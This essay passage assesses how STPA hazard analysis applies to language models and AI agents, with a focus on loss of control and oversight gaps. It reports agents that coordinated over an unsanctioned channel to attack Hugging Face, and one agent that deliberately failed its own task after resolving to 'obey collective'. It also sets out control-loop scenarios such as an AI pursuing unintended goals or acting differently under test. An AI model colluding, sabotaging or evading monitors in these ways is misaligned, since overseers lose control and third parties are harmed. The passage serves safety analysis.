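The problem does not arise when a language model has a narrow job. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a system that reads weekly reports by managers at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, which supports US space programmes. One language model picks out the paragraphs with bad news. A second compares reports about different customers and marks those that are at least 65% similar, so that a person can check whether several customers share a problem.

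Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures, found 69 scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions and 86 in which something goes wrong after the command, and proposed more than 100 remedies. One of the most useful hazards they identified has nothing to do with AI. Managers may leave bad news out of their reports, and then no model can find it. The hazards of too many false alarms and too many missed problems conflict, as they do for the pedestrian detector, and Crombie and Byrne set no figure for either. Their analysis shows that STPA works on a language model used as a kind of detector, much as Rismani and colleagues found for their three cases.

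An agent with a few tools is a harder case. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the hiking-trail study, considers an agent that can list and change calendar events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. Reading the calendar, moving the meeting and sending an email were all legitimate steps, and the harm came from combining them.

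The researchers start from what the user and the colleagues value and derive the requirement that emails must not reveal private information. They turn this requirement into a rule for software outside the agent. The software would intercept each use of a tool and block private data from entering an email. To check the rules, the researchers use a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. It finds leaks only when the rules are absent.

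This resembles Leveson's switch on the access door, because the rule holds whatever the language model writes. But Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the intercepting software, and it will depend on labels. If the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the email goes out, just as a drone crosses its fence if the distance reading is wrong. They also limit their proposal to agents with a specific task. They consider general-purpose agents difficult to secure because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for something with so wide a scope. Dobbe called large language models unsafe by design for the same reason.

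### How people lose control of an AI system

Others think STPA can be applied more widely. In an April webcast, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI, 2026) teaches it as a way to analyse AI systems in general. The institute recommends the method while also saying that AI brings novel risks compared with traditional software.

The most systematic attempt concerns loss of control, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start with a single control loop in which people oversee a system that contains an AI. These controllers receive information about the system's behaviour and can update it, restrict it or shut it down. For each part of the loop, the researchers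 asked how the properties of advanced AI could make it inadequate. They collected the answers in a table of prompts for the fourth step of STPA, where the handbook gave the analysts of the invented car little help. The paper describes 16 scenarios.

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The controllers' rules for acting | 5 | Safety constraints are missing or out of date; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the rules after a quiet period |
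| The controllers' beliefs about the AI | 6 | They overestimate or underestimate its abilities; they assume it will behave in use as it did in tests |
| The AI itself | 4 | It pursues goals other than the intended ones and follows commands only when they fit |
| The link between them | 1 | It rejects a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

Eleven of the 16 scenarios originate with the people in charge, which is the best evidence that the analysis carries over. Uber's supervisors had the same kind of false belief about their operators, and that part of the accident involved no neural network. Kroll and colleagues also argue that systems safety applies to very large models. Tests for bias or harmful output measure a component, and good scores make little difference if managers can release the product after a bad one.

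Barrett and colleagues also answer the problem of listing actions. Leveson's method has always included people, who are also opaque and sometimes deceive. A chief executive can control an organisation of thousands without knowing everything its employees might do, by limiting what they may sign or spend and having someone check. The comparison is good, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge its limits. AI systems may differ from people in speed and in how widely they can deceive, and controlling an AI far more capable than its overseers is a different challenge from running a company.

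The table also counts against part of the conventional view. The six false beliefs are about the model, and correcting them takes evidence about the model. STPA can identify "it behaved well in testing" as an assumption that needs checking, but it can't supply a test that would reveal a model behaving well only because it is being tested. Ten of the 16 scenarios, these six and the four about the AI itself, depend on what the model aims at or can do. So STPA still applies to language models and AI agents, but the claim that engineers need no new kind of evidence looks weaker than it did for the pedestrian detector, which had no reason to behave differently in a test.

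Barrett and colleagues call their list preliminary. It covers only one loop, during operation, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI whose general abilities match or exceed people's. They tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent reads chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. They did not test whether analysts with the list find more than analysts without it.

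### An agent that writes code

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a more demanding case, an agent that writes and runs code inside a company developing advanced AI. (Fillingham also worked on the 2025 paper, so the two are not independent.) They reconstructed a typical company from public documents. Their eight hazards include:

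- the agent has more permissions than its task requires;
- its output goes into use without an effective independent check;
- the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities;
- the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and step in.

An analyst can derive constraints from these without predicting what the agent will do. For the last one, public documents suggest that a person may look at a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends. Suppose an agent runs one command every ten seconds for an hour. When somebody looks, it has run 360 commands and the first is 90 minutes old. An order to stop then comes too late to prevent the irreversible effects of any early command, so either the agent must wait for approval before such commands or the check must happen while it works. Like the 16.2 m for the car, this requirement comes from comparing two times, and it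 holds for any agent working at that speed.

The researchers also used a related method to compare developers' published safety policies with the controls they imply. The policies name somebody who may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit. They also mention the power to pause or restrict a model but do not say who holds it, a gap that no test of a model could have found. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned the role without publishing it.

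The weakness appears where the agent is the controller. The table of unsafe control actions lists only two commands for it, "write code" and "execute shell commands". A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, and it can start any program. The list is complete only because the second entry covers nearly everything. Bowers and Thomas likewise assumed that the Valkyrie's agent could do anything, but a limiter could clip each of its commands, whereas a shell command has no maximum value.

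The researchers instead call such a command unsafe if it exceeds the scope of the assigned task. This definition is as vague as the term "pedestrian". For example, it does not settle whether an agent asked to fix a fault may also update the shared software that caused it. Colleagues would usually agree in a given case, but a filter needs a rule. The constraint on permissions is more useful because engineers can enforce it without judging each command. An agent without write access to the shared software cannot change it, however the task is interpreted.

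The method produced more than the team could handle. A language model proposed about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance sorted them into 35 types after checking. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this may have skewed the results, and they do not rank the hazards because they lack data on how often events occur. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools of this kind, treating the language model as one of the controllers. It finds, for example, that a tool might email a report while errors are unresolved, or fail to log a request to the model. These findings about record-keeping are worthwhile, but none of the examples concerns a model that overlooks a hazard.

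### A channel nobody drew

Every constraint so far assumes that the diagram shows who can influence whom. That assumption failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Mint's summary of the findings, *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 eventually joined the attack.

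A control diagram of the tests as OpenAI intended them would have shown separate agents with no arrows between them. In STPA's third step, analysts check every command in the diagram, so they would have had none to check between agents. Leveson and Thomas's four types of unsafe control action are complete only for commands in the diagram.

The board may also have changed who was in control. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents delegated work to one another, and that one agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning and then ran an experiment that would make it fail its own task. In STAMP's terms, the group had begun to act as a controller by issuing commands to its members, and no diagram of the tests would have shown it in that role.

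Older accidents, such as the DC-10's loss of an engine, also involved connections that engineers had not drawn. But unlike a falling engine, an AI agent can look for another route when engineers block the first one.

Defenders of STPA can reply that the method exists to find missing constraints like this one. Analysts would not have to foresee a message board to name the hazard that agents meant to work alone influence each other's work. They could turn that hazard into a constraint, then ask what enforces the separation and who would find out if it failed. The defenders are right about the hazard, since OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated and somebody had therefore already thought of the constraint. The exchange still reached 70,000 messages, so either nobody able to stop it learned of it in time or nobody acted. Both are standard causes in STPA's fourth step.

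It is less clear that analysts would have got that far. Barrett and colleagues had put interactions among several agents out of scope, and the diagram that Carlucci and colleagues published in June contains a single agent. Both teams simplified deliberately. The second team's background material lists unmonitored channels among the risks that developers recognise, and its hazard of excessive permissions would cover an agent that can reach a message board it doesn't need. The method could therefore have covered the problem, but both teams left out the relevant arrow when they applied it to loss of control. The constraint is easy to name afterwards, as it was after the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco.

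The constraint also has to limit each agent to exchanging data with the services its test requires. A rule that bans known channels fails as soon as an agent finds another, whereas this limit works even if nobody has thought of the other channels. Like the drone's fence, it works whatever the agent intends. Its weak point is enforcement. The drone could not search for a gap in its fence, but these agents were working on security problems, which require finding gaps.

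Engineers therefore need evidence that the barrier withstands a capable opponent, and repeated trials with well-behaved agents won't provide it. Security specialists have long collected such evidence about human attackers, and STPA-Sec already covers deliberate attacks, so this evidence is less novel than evidence about training data. But engineers have to renew it whenever the model improves, because a barrier that held against one agent may not hold against its successor. Carlucci and colleagues make a related point about monitors, which may still be calibrated to the old model when a new one arrives.

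The constraint also depends on feedback, and here the incident leaves STPA's users with a harder problem. According to Mother Jones, METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze the records because it did not have time to read them by hand. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Hobbs and colleagues' filter also shared its source of information with the network it checked, but a safety pilot could check independently by looking out of the window.

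METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would ask how the agents' apparent motives arose from their training, which would require running the models and examining the training data. A control diagram can show that this feedback is missing and who should receive it, but finding out why the agents acted as they did takes evidence about the models themselves.
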